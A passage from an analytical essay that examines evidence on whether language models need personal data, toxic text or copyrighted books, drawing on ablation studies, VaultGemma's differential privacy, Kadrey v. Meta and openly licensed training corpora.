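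It corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the unfiltered one, the image's weight is

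$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An image with $p = 0.8$ therefore counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

Reweighting the training data, without adding new pictures, undermines the argument that an image generator needs sexual images to show women as often as before. OpenAI's comparison of the two models alone would have left that argument open. But word counts in captions are a rough measure. They indicate how often women appear in the training data, and a model could still draw women less well or in a narrower range of situations.

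For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating images of women. Some of the restored images were probably harmless and had been removed by mistake, so the improvement doesn't show that the model needed explicit material.

### Which claims the experiments support

For language models, a developer could reasonably claim that toxic text somewhat improves a small model's ability to detect abuse, and that it may make abuse easier to suppress with inference-time intervention or direct preference optimization. The stronger claim that a model must see bad content to avoid it doesn't fit the results with rewritten text.

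The language models that these researchers pretrained on filtered, rewritten or deliberately toxic text had at most 1.7 billion parameters. The effect of removing toxic text could change with model size, as the effect of removing viral proteins did. To justify training a much larger model on toxic text, a developer could compare it with rewritten text and a labelled set of abusive messages, using the same budget for each. The developer could then test how well the models recognise toxic text and avoid producing it.

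## Removing personal information and retraining

European law applies its necessity test to personal data, so a court would learn more from an ablation that removed personal data than from one that removed toxic text or viral proteins. Researchers have trained several models after removing some personal information from the training data. But "personal information" can cover very different amounts of text, and most of these experiments removed only a very small part of what the GDPR covers.

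### Three boundaries for personal data

The narrowest kind of removal deletes or replaces identifiers that have a recognisable format, such as email addresses. A program can find most of these with regular expressions, which are search patterns like "some characters, an @ sign, then a domain name". If a local news page read "Ana Novak, a nurse from Ptuj, lost her driving licence in March", followed by her email address, this method could remove the address, but readers would still learn who lost her licence.

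A broader kind of removal also masks the names of private individuals. The page would then describe an unnamed nurse from Ptuj, and her neighbours might still recognise her. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, call details like her job and town indirect identifiers. In a set of medical records, they treat any word that occurs in only one patient's documents as an indirect identifier, even an ordinary word like "vertebra". They therefore argue that masking names is pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation.

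Names are also harder to find than email addresses. Finding them usually takes a model, and a developer who wants to keep news about politicians has to tell private people from public ones. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) say in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that model-based detection tools are too slow for a pretraining corpus.

The broadest kind of removal takes out everything relating to an identifiable living person, which is close to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The whole sentence about the nurse would go, as would most news reports, biographies of living people and many forum threads. Searching for patterns is not enough to find all this text. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that techniques for cleaning data rest on assumptions too narrow for the ways people reveal private matters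 in language. They recommend training only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. That rule would still keep some personal data, such as a politician's press release about her own career.

The narrowest boundary covers very little text. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, which has 383 billion tokens, contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and 0.3 million North American phone numbers. If each took up ten tokens, they would make up less than 0.05% of the corpus. Removing them seems unlikely to harm a model, except when the filter removes other text by mistake. Only about 22% of the 1.3 million strings that the phone number detector flagged were phone numbers. One common false alarm is 2147483647, which begins with a Dallas area code but is the largest number that many computer programs can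 store in a standard integer.

The privacy benefit of removal is easier to see, because models can reproduce personal information from their training data. Subramani and colleagues gave models the text that came before each of 483 real identifiers in the Pile. A model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, and one with 160 million parameters completed 2.7%.

### Replacing identifiers in Korean text

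Park, Han and colleagues (2021) made the clearest comparison between a model trained on altered text and an otherwise identical one trained on the original, in *KLUE*, a set of eight tests of how well models understand Korean. They used regular expressions to find 16 kinds of identifier, including phone numbers, email and postal addresses, bank accounts, passport numbers and usernames after an @ sign, but not people's names. They replaced each identifier with a fake one in the same format, which altered 1.2% of their full pretraining collection.

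For the comparison, they trained two 110-million-parameter models on one corpus from that collection, about 1.9 billion words of news, books and dialogue. One was trained on the original text and the other on the version with fake identifiers. They then fine-tuned both models on each task.

| Task | Original text | Fake identifiers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting headlines by topic | 83.40 | 83.39 | −0.01 |
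| Rating how similar two sentences are | 92.06 | 91.11 | −0.95 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 81.60 | 78.50 | −3.10 |
| Finding names, places and dates | 84.84 | 84.99 | +0.15 |
| Identifying how two entities are related | 65.25 | 62.79 | −2.46 |
| Analysing grammar | 92.17 | 92.02 | −0.15 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 62.13 | 62.88 | +0.75 |
| Tracking a customer's requests in a dialogue | 47.14 | 46.21 | −0.93 |

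Park and colleagues call the losses minimal, which is true for most tasks but less clear for the two with larger drops. The 3.1-point gap on the inference test is probably not due to the choice of questions, because the test has 3,000 of them. It could still be due to random variation between training runs, since the researchers report only one score for each corpus. Elsewhere in the study, changing how the model split words into tokens moved the inference score by only half a point, which is weak evidence that the score varies little between runs.

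If the drop is real, the missing phone numbers probably didn't cause it. It seems more plausible that the patterns also matched dates, prices or statistics, and that replacing these with random digits made some passages contradict themselves. If so, a more precise filter would recover the loss without restoring any personal data. Park and colleagues could have checked this by training a third model on text with the same number of harmless strings scrambled.

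The experiment shows that a small model can do without real identifiers on most of the eight tasks, if losing about a point is acceptable. None of the tasks measures whether a model can recall facts about people. The unchanged score for finding names also doesn't show whether removing names would matter, because the names were still in the training text.

Results for medical text are similar. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which a Swedish clinical model pretrained on pseudonymised records performed almost identically to one pretrained on the originals. Hospitals often go further and replace identifiers with blanks or markers. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on text with such markers and on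 text with realistic substitutes. They note that few people had studied how redacted training text affects a model, even though models trained on such text had become popular.

Models like BERT learn by predicting words that the developer has hidden. To keep such models from learning to produce identifying words, Boutet and colleagues never hid names or indirect identifiers when adapting the models to medical and legal documents. The models could still use these words as context. The researchers report that the models kept most of their usefulness.

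### Apertus

Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, applies the same idea to a much larger corpus. The first release, in September 2025, had models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers say they removed personally identifiable information. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes using patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replacing each with a marker, which left names, phone numbers and biographies in the corpus.

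The developers also exempted mathematical text and code, because patterns for detecting personal information produce so many false positives there. Code can still contain passwords and access keys as well as names and email addresses, and researchers labelled all of these for *SantaCoder* (2023), an earlier open code model.

Apertus performs well for an open model. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, trained the models further on trillions of additional tokens and report that the smaller one now leads fully open models of its class on knowledge, instruction following and cultural tests. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that a competitive open model needs the email addresses on ordinary web pages. But there seems to be no twin trained on unaltered text, so nobody can say whether the replacements cost Apertus anything. The developers also left about 2% of tokens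 out of the loss calculation to stop the models from learning passages word for word. A comparison with some other company's model would mix the effects of both measures with many other differences. (Apertus's treatment of websites that refuse crawlers matters more for copyright.)

### When removing one person's data exposes another's

In the examples so far, the removed identifiers were essentially noise, and removing them barely changed test scores. But removing identifiers can greatly change what other personal information appears in the model's output. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 unrelated snippets of web text and counted how many of the addresses appeared in its continuations.

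The first experiment tested the effect of adding addresses. It used ten models, trained on 10% of the addresses, 20%, and so on up to 100%. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the training text. Those in the first 10% became up to about seven times as likely to appear in a model's output once the other 90% were added.

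The researchers then deleted every address the model had output, as a company might after people opt out, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data. The new model output addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds before the same snippets produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also led to new ones being output. To rule out chance, the researchers repeated the original training five times without deleting anything, and these models output fewer different addresses than the ones trained after a deletion.

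The first model had already assigned fairly high probabilities to the newly revealed addresses, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start. Shared names also affect which addresses become extractable. In a related experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after further training on other text. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the text that contained matching names and repeated that training, only 10 of the 177 became extractable.

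These were fine-tuning runs, and Borkar and colleagues measured leaks rather than capability, so the results can't show whether a model needs email addresses. But they complicate the search for a less intrusive alternative to removing all email addresses, because deleting data only for people who ask protects them but may expose others. Removing the whole category would avoid that risk. The results also show that the effect of each deletion depends on what data remains, so adding up the effects of single deletions can give the wrong answer for a category.

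### Facts about people

Replacing email addresses removes almost nothing that a user would want to ask about, but removing biographies and news would remove facts. The best indication of how much that would matter comes from an older study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022). The researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the researchers report that this relationship is causal.

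They also estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. That estimate is four years old, and training methods have changed a great deal since. But a model can't work out someone's birthplace from general principles, so its accuracy on such questions probably still depends on the number of relevant documents, though perhaps less than it did.

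This suggests that the cost of removal falls very unevenly. Thousands of documents may mention where a prime minister was born, and a model trained without them would lose a fact it had learned well. A nurse in Ptuj may appear in two, from which the model would probably have learned little that it could reliably recall. Masking private people's names while keeping public figures' might therefore cost almost nothing on questions of fact. (That doesn't make private people safe. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, a single appearance was enough for some email addresses to leak.)

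Kandpal and colleagues also found that models depended less on relevant pretraining documents when they could retrieve text while answering a question. For example, a company could let its chatbot look up the prime minister's birthplace. This would still involve processing personal data, but only the data needed for that question.

### Limiting the influence of every document

Differential privacy, which Feldman treated as a limit on memorisation, has an exact definition. Let $D'$ be the corpus $D$ with one unit removed, such as one document. A training recipe $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of corpora and every set $O$ of possible models,

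$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the two corpora produce nearly the same range of models, so nobody can tell from the model whether the unit was there. The $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Google used this method to pretrain VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, and described the training in a technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). At each step, the training program calculates how each sequence of 1,024 tokens would change the parameters, and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the changes and adds random noise. Each step used about 518,000 sequences, and in any direction the noise was typically about 0.6 times the limit for one sequence. If 10,000 sequences all change the parameters in the same direction, their combined effect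 can be thousands of times larger than the noise. A detail that occurs in only one sequence has an effect about as large as the noise, and the program picks the sequences for each step at random, so an observer can't be sure that the detail was in the training data at all.

The developers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million excerpts from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some. But VaultGemma scored well below Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and on some tests its scores were closer to those of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

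| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is widest for trivia, as expected from the memorisation theorems, since obscure facts appear in few documents. However, Gemma 3 had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. Each model wrote Wikipedia articles, and another language model checked their claims against the real ones. On science topics, an average of 39.5%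 of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated all of these articles. VaultGemma did worse than both ordinary Gemma models, though neither is an exact match for it.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how many times a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise to bring $\varepsilon$ to 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. An $\varepsilon$ of 13 can't be a general threshold, because VaultGemma had an $\varepsilon$ of only 2 and still answered some trivia questions. Its very large batches probably helped, since noise matters less when it is spread over more sequences. The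 experiment still suggests that a hospital with a small dataset would have trouble teaching a model new facts when training with noise.

### One document or a whole category

VaultGemma may not be good evidence about whether a model needs personal data. Its training hardly depends on any one sequence, so almost certainly no single sequence is necessary for what it can do. The formal guarantee is weaker. With $\varepsilon = 2$, removing a sequence could divide the model's expected score by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. If VaultGemma's expected score in school science is 51.8%, the guarantee only rules out a fall below 7.0%. It is implausible that removing one sequence among billions would do that much damage, but the guarantee alone doesn't exclude it.

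The guarantee is practically useless for a whole category because the limit grows exponentially with the number of sequences removed. For $k$ sequences the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which at $\varepsilon = 2$ is already about 485 million for ten sequences. A model could satisfy the guarantee even if everything it learned about casual conversation came from forum posts, because no single post was essential.

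VaultGemma's unit of protection is a sequence, so even a single person's data may fall outside the protection. Someone who appears in 50 sequences counts as 50 units. Repeated copies of the same document also count as separate units, and the developers sampled some documents as many as seven times.

The lower scores don't measure the value of personal data either, because the noise limits what a model can learn from a chemistry textbook just as much as from someone's blog. The trivia test on which VaultGemma has a 28.5-point deficit includes questions about rivers and chemical elements. A model trained without personal data or noise might do much better on those questions and much worse on questions about living people.

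### Hiding names in the prompt

Removing personal information from a user's question takes far less work than removing it from a corpus, and the results may hint at how models use names. Deußer and colleagues took the prompts of eleven benchmarks and replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with numbered labels. Each name kept the same label throughout a text, so "London" and "Berlin" had different location labels wherever they appeared. They gave the original and altered questions to five language models, and put the names back into the answers before scoring them.

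Scores fell by a few points on most benchmarks, but on RGB, which tests whether a model can combine information from several retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini fell from 80% to 32% and Qwen2.5-72B from 82% to 38%. Four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 points. The researchers suspect that names can trigger false associations a model has memorised.

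All of these models were trained on ordinary text full of names, then tested on text without them. A model pretrained on numbered labels might handle them far better, or it might never learn what the names mean. We therefore can't infer from the scores what would happen if a developer masked names in a training corpus. Some of the damage also came from masking words unrelated to people. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, and the model gave the wrong answer.

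On a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 70% when numbered labels replaced the names but only 52% when the same blank marker replaced every name. With identical blanks, a reader can't tell who did what to whom. Training on a corpus full of them might also make it harder for a model to learn to follow a story, though this would need to be tested. A fair ablation should therefore use consistent invented names.

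### Removing everything the GDPR covers

A limited search found no published study that removed all personal data, as the GDPR defines it, from a large pretraining corpus, trained a model on the rest, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered corpus. One likely reason is that such data is hard to identify. Another is that the filter would remove so much ordinary writing that researchers would have trouble replacing it with text of the same kinds.

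Even a rough version would be informative. Researchers could remove every document that names a living person, replace the lost text with novels, old newspapers and biographies of the dead (whom the GDPR doesn't cover), and train small models on the original and modified corpora. The filter would miss anonymous posts whose authors are still identifiable, but it would come much closer to the legal category of personal data than replacing phone numbers does.

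A model can't answer questions about living people from memory unless its training data contained facts about them, and those facts are personal data whatever document they come from. Any substitute that taught the model who leads the opposition in Slovenia, for example, would belong to the category that the developer had removed. Personal data is therefore necessary for this capability almost by definition, unless the permitted substitutes include a search tool. This need doesn't justify collecting everyone's posts, because news about public figures would supply most of what users ask about.

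The case is weaker for slang, regional languages and back-and-forth conversation, which Meta had in mind. These appear mostly in text people write about themselves and each other, so removing that text could well hurt a model's grasp of them. But how a language works is not personal information, and fiction, subtitles and consenting users' posts might teach it too. Stories about invented people could presumably also teach a model to work out whom "she" refers to.

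Mathematics, programming and most of natural science seem to need personal data the least. Scientific papers name their authors, but a developer could delete the names and keep the chemistry. If the resulting model were noticeably worse at chemistry, the developer should first check whether the filter had mistaken chemical terms for names, as Deußer and colleagues' software did with the Sun.

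## Copyrighted books: court evidence and models trained on substitutes

In copyright disputes, the people objecting wrote the text themselves, and developers have answered them with unusually strong claims of need. The best-known claim is in OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), which the company sent to a House of Lords committee in December 2023. The committee had asked what options there were for building models without copyrighted data. OpenAI replied that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code. It added that training only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

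The claim is probably true if read literally, but it is weak evidence about whether a model needs a narrower category such as pirated novels, because copyrighted material includes almost all modern writing, even text whose owners have agreed to its use. OpenAI mentioned in the same document that it licensed some of its data and had a deal with the Associated Press, and that material is copyrighted too. The only alternative it discussed was very old material, which leaves out other options such as recent text that anyone may reuse under an open licence. The words "today's leading" also set the threshold $\tau$ at the level of the best models on the market, so a slightly weaker model would not count. OpenAI cited no experiment to support the claim.

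### Meta's tests of pirated books

The lawsuit *Kadrey v. Meta* produced better evidence. Thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train Llama. Meta had downloaded the books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free copies of works regardless of copyright. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts and ruled for Meta in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

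About two-thirds of the training data for the first two generations of Llama came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. But Meta's staff especially wanted books. Books are usually well written, and they keep a consistent style and structure over many pages, which helps a model learn to work with a lot of text at once. One employee called books the "best resources we can think of".

In October 2022, Meta downloaded the shadow library LibGen to test whether its contents were worth training on, planning to license those books or similar ones if they were. Meta ran ablations, and some results became public through the lawsuit. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that Llama's performance on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, improved by 4.5% when science, technology and fiction books were added, and by 6% when only fiction was added. On SIQA, the test of social situations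 also used to evaluate VaultGemma, the gain was 5.5%.

Oddly, the larger collection helped less. The science and technology books may have displaced some of the fiction, if Meta kept the total number of tokens fixed, or the difference may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the gains are in percentage points or relative to the earlier score, so a 6% gain on a score of 70% could mean a new score of 76% or 74.2%.

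These benefits are marginal, whatever their exact size, and the authors' lawyers relied on that. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that pirating books could not be necessary for developing a language model, because Meta had itself built "non-LibGen" models from other material. According to the filing, the pirated books only made Llama "marginally better relative to some of its competitors". The non-LibGen models refute the claim that a language model of any quality needs LibGen, but not the claim that Llama needed those books to match its best rivals.

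No benchmark could show that Meta needed *pirated* copies, though. A licensed copy of a novel contains the same words as a pirated one, so a model trained on either would score the same. Licensing costs more money and takes more time, so the dispute over piracy is about the budget $B$.

### One book and a whole library

Meta also argued that no single book mattered. According to a *Vanity Fair* article quoted by the computer scientist Nick Vincent, one of Meta's expert witnesses said a single book changed performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Researchers usually score models on 3,270 BoolQ questions, and 0.06% of those is about two questions. Changing the random seed could easily have a larger effect, so this kind of experiment can hardly detect what one book contributes.

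Both figures can be correct, because a model can learn some of the same things from different books. Suppose a model has trained on 100,000 books, and every tenfold increase in the number of books adds one point to its score. These numbers are invented, but diminishing returns of roughly this kind are common.

| Books removed | Fall in score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 |
| 10,000 (one large publisher's) | 0.05 |
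| 50,000 | 0.3 |
| 90,000 | 1 |
| 99,999 | 5 |

The books are jointly worth 5 points, yet any author can truthfully be told that the model would do as well without theirs. Adding up 100,000 separate single-book effects gives only 0.43 points, less than a tenth of the joint effect. (Methods that estimate the influence of training examples without retraining have similar trouble with groups.)

In April 2025, Vincent argued that no purely technical method can determine how large a group of data producers to consider, since the appropriate size depends on how well they can coordinate. The 0.06% figure is relevant only if every author bargains alone. At the other extreme, if everyone who ever produced training data acted together, they could claim credit for all of a model's performance. Vincent considers both cases unrealistic and would rather measure the value of data for economic sectors, companies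 and interest groups.

A test of whether books are necessary should remove the same books that the decision covers. If one novelist asks Meta to leave out one novel, the test should measure the effect of removing that novel, and Meta could hardly say it needs the book. A court deciding whether developers may train on unlicensed books in general should look at the effect of removing them all. Meta relied on the value of books as a category to justify copying them, and on the negligible value of each book to explain why nobody would pay for it. These positions are consistent, but the first concerns the effect of removing all the books and the second concerns the effect of removing one.

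Grouping can help developers as well as authors. In the invented example, a developer that licensed 10,000 of the 100,000 books would keep four of the five points. If real returns diminish that fast, books could be valuable as a category even though a developer could do without most of them.

### What "reasonably necessary" meant

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Necessity came up mainly under the third factor, because Meta had copied entire books.

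The authors' lawyers objected that Meta had offered no evidence of how much a whole book adds compared with part of one. They also cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case about copying video game code, in which the court used "necessary" to mean that no other method was available. They argued that Meta failed this test because it could have licensed many of the same books. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that copying an entire work is acceptable where it is reasonable for the purpose. An earlier court, for example, had let an image search engine copy whole pictures because copying less would have made it less useful.

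Chhabria agreed with Meta on this factor. Everyone accepted that language models work better with more high-quality text, he reasoned, so training on a whole book helps a model more than training on half of it. He concluded that using the whole book was "reasonably necessary."

This test requires only that more text helps, so it is much weaker than necessity as defined at the start, and weaker than the European test, which asks about less intrusive alternatives. But the factor had little influence on the result. Chhabria doubted that the amount copied was especially relevant, because neither side's expert could make Llama reproduce more than 50 tokens of any of the authors' books.

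It also isn't obvious that a whole book is better training data than half of one. A developer with a fixed number of training tokens would replace the missing half with other text, perhaps half of another book. Length alone wouldn't make the whole book better, at least for early versions of Llama, because half of a 100,000-word novel is already more than ten times as long as the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 could handle at once. Testing this on a small model would have taken fairly little compute, but the judge decided the point without such an experiment.

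Chhabria did not find that a good language model needs copyrighted books. He came closest when he discussed competition from AI-written books, writing that a model trained only on public domain books "would presumably, all else equal, lag significantly behind". He cited Meta's expert and the general observation that models improve with more text. His presumption is reasonable for a model trained on fewer books with nothing in their place, but a developer without copyrighted books would look for other text.

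### Evidence of need can also be evidence of harm

In an American court, evidence that books improve a model may help both the developer and the writers suing it. The fourth fair use factor, market harm, is usually the most important, and Chhabria thought that a language model could do serious harm by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never copied a sentence. He called this market dilution, and wrote that the relevant comparison is between models trained on copyrighted books and models trained without them. If training on novels makes Llama much better at writing novels, that strengthens both Meta's claim to need them and the novelists' claim that the training hurts them.

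The thirteen authors barely raised this argument and presented no meaningful evidence for it. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce pieces of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training. Chhabria rejected both claims and ruled for Meta on that record. The ruling binds only these authors, and Chhabria stressed that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He expected that copying protected works for training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

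A future plaintiff could use an ablation to supply the missing evidence. Researchers could train one model with copyrighted romance novels and another with the same number of tokens from other sources in their place, then ask readers which model's romances they prefer. BoolQ would not help because it tests answers to yes-or-no questions rather than the qualities people buy novels for.

A newer case may produce such evidence. On 5 May 2026, Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. In a client alert for Holland & Knight, the lawyer Courtney Batliner (2026) writes that the case focuses on how Meta obtained the works and on demonstrable harm to the market, including from outputs that may substitute for the originals. Fortune (2026) quoted Meta's reply that courts have "rightly found" that training on copyrighted material can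 be fair use.

### Would developers pay?

Meta warned that a ruling against it would threaten the development of AI in the United States. Chhabria called it ridiculous to think that such rulings would stop the technology. If the works are as necessary as the companies say, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders". He added that if developers used only public domain works rather than pay for copyrighted books, they would show that they didn't need those books as badly as they claimed.

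Meta argued that a market for licences to train on books could not form. The relevant rights often belong to authors rather than publishers, so a developer might have to negotiate hundreds of thousands of deals for books that are each worth almost nothing to it. Books are also only a small part of the text a model trains on. According to an internal strategy document, no reasonable licensing budget could buy the tens of trillions of good tokens an advanced model requires.

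The record gives some support to each side. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and only one publisher sent a price. But Meta abandoned the negotiations after confirming that LibGen already held most of what certain publishers could offer. The authors' lawyers also quoted an internal message warning that if Meta licensed even one book, it wouldn't "be able to lean into the fair use strategy". The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensed training data, told a committee of the UK Parliament that AI companies and rights holders had made at least 30 very large deals before 2025, and that there was no technical barrier to more.

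Chhabria's test is a sensible check on exaggeration, but payment is a poor measure of necessity. A company may pay a lot for a two-point lead over a competitor. It may refuse to pay for something it needs while a free copy is available, which was Meta's situation in 2023. And the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to in 2025, which Fortune mentions, reflects the legal risk of past copying as well as the value of the books.

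### Estimating the effect of Books3 from outside

Few people can retrain a commercial model, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the effect of books on models already released. In *Cloze Encounters* (2025), the economists Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj studied Books3, a collection of pirated books that many developers used, including Meta for the first versions of Llama. They gave models passages from books with a character's name removed and asked them to fill it in. A model that fills in the right name has probably learned something from that book or from text about it.

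Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. Popular books were more likely to be in Books3, and they are more likely to be reviewed, quoted and discussed on fan sites. A model might therefore perform better on them even if it had never trained on Books3.

Jia and Nagaraj dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. The idea is to find something that affects whether a book is in the collection but has no other connection with how well a model knows the book. If $Z$ is such an instrument with two values, the effect of inclusion is

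$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid Z=0]}{\Pr[\text{in Books3} \mid Z=1] - \Pr[\text{in Books3} \mid Z=0]}$$

Suppose books with $Z=1$ are 20 percentage points more likely to be in Books3, and models are 1 percentage point more accurate on them. If inclusion is the only reason for the difference in accuracy, it must raise accuracy by 5 points for the books whose inclusion depended on $Z$. If $Z$ also affects how often people discuss a book online, the estimate is wrong, and no statistical test can fully rule out such an effect.

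Jia and Nagaraj found that a book's inclusion in Books3 improved models' accuracy. This is evidence, obtained without the companies' cooperation, that the books contributed to commercial models. The true effect of training on a book might be larger than the estimate, because a book missing from Books3 could still have reached a model through LibGen.

The law professor Matthew Sag objects that the test measures how well a model recalls books, not how useful it is. This is largely right. Being able to name a minor character in a thriller doesn't help a model write an email. Some people, such as students, benefit from a model that knows what happens in books, but a developer could meet much of that demand with summaries and reviews. The study supports the first of the four claims, that the category contributed to a capability. It can't show what models would lose in reasoning or writing without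 Books3, and it doesn't test any substitute.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

Researchers can test substitutes directly by training a model without the contested data. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. The text came from 30 sources and includes research papers, code, government documents, Wikipedia and old books. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma v0.1, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

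Both models were competitive with Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which had trained on similar numbers of tokens. The model trained on fewer tokens scored about 42% on the MMLU exam questions, against about 35% for the first Llama, and was also better at programming. Its clearest weakness was on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how an everyday scene continues. It scored about 63% on that test, against about 76% for the first Llama.

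That pattern makes sense given the sources. A model can learn facts and programming from research papers and code, but they contain few descriptions of someone washing a dog or fixing a bicycle. Personal blogs and modern fiction contain many, but most of this writing is not openly licensed. If a developer cares about everyday situations, the missing text could matter more than the average score suggests.

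Llama and Comma also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of copyright. Comma's developers could draw on two more years of training research and choose a mixture with plenty of code. Still, Comma beat the first Llama on MMLU without Books3, so Books3 was not necessary for that score.

This result does not strictly contradict OpenAI's claim, for two reasons. Most openly licensed text is still under copyright, so Comma did use copyrighted materials, but with permission. And a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters was not among the leading models even when OpenAI made the claim. By 2025, the best open models of about that size had trained on more than ten times as many tokens and scored far higher than Comma. Kandpal and colleagues already had to repeat much of their text to reach two trillion tokens. Whether open text could support a leading model therefore depends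 on how much of it exists and how many times a model can usefully train on the same text.

The result also depends on the licences being accurate. People sometimes upload other people's work under an open licence without permission, and a filter that relies on the label will keep the text. Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid sources where this was likely. A few mislabelled novels among trillions of tokens could matter to the novelists but would probably not change Comma's scores.

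### Leaving out websites that refuse crawlers

A less drastic option is to keep training on web text but exclude sites whose publishers opt out. Many publishers do this with a file called robots.txt, which tells AI companies' crawlers, the programs that download web pages, to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the text of websites that had opted out by January 2025. They called the difference in performance the data compliance gap, which is $\Delta$ in the notation used earlier, with the opted-out websites as the category $C$.

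For general knowledge, the gap was close to zero, probably because other websites still report the same events when a newspaper opts out. In specialised fields such as biomedical research, however, leaving out major publishers lowered performance. A clinical trial may appear in full in only one journal, so there is less text to replace it. This finding may be relevant to Elsevier, one of the publishers now suing Meta.

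Fan and colleagues also tried adding the withheld text late in training, to a model previously trained only on compliant data. A developer could therefore build the general model without text from websites that object, then license text from a few medical publishers, which is far more practical than negotiating with website owners across the whole web.

This is limited evidence about books for two reasons. Website operators decide what their robots.txt files block, and those who host pirated novels have no reason to turn crawlers away, so the filtered data may still include pirated books. Models of 1.5 billion parameters may also learn too little about obscure subjects to show what a larger model would lose, just as the smallest protein models learned too little about viruses. The developers of Apertus also removed the text of websites that had opted out, even from web archives collected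 before the websites objected. Apertus is therefore some evidence that the approach works at a larger scale, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

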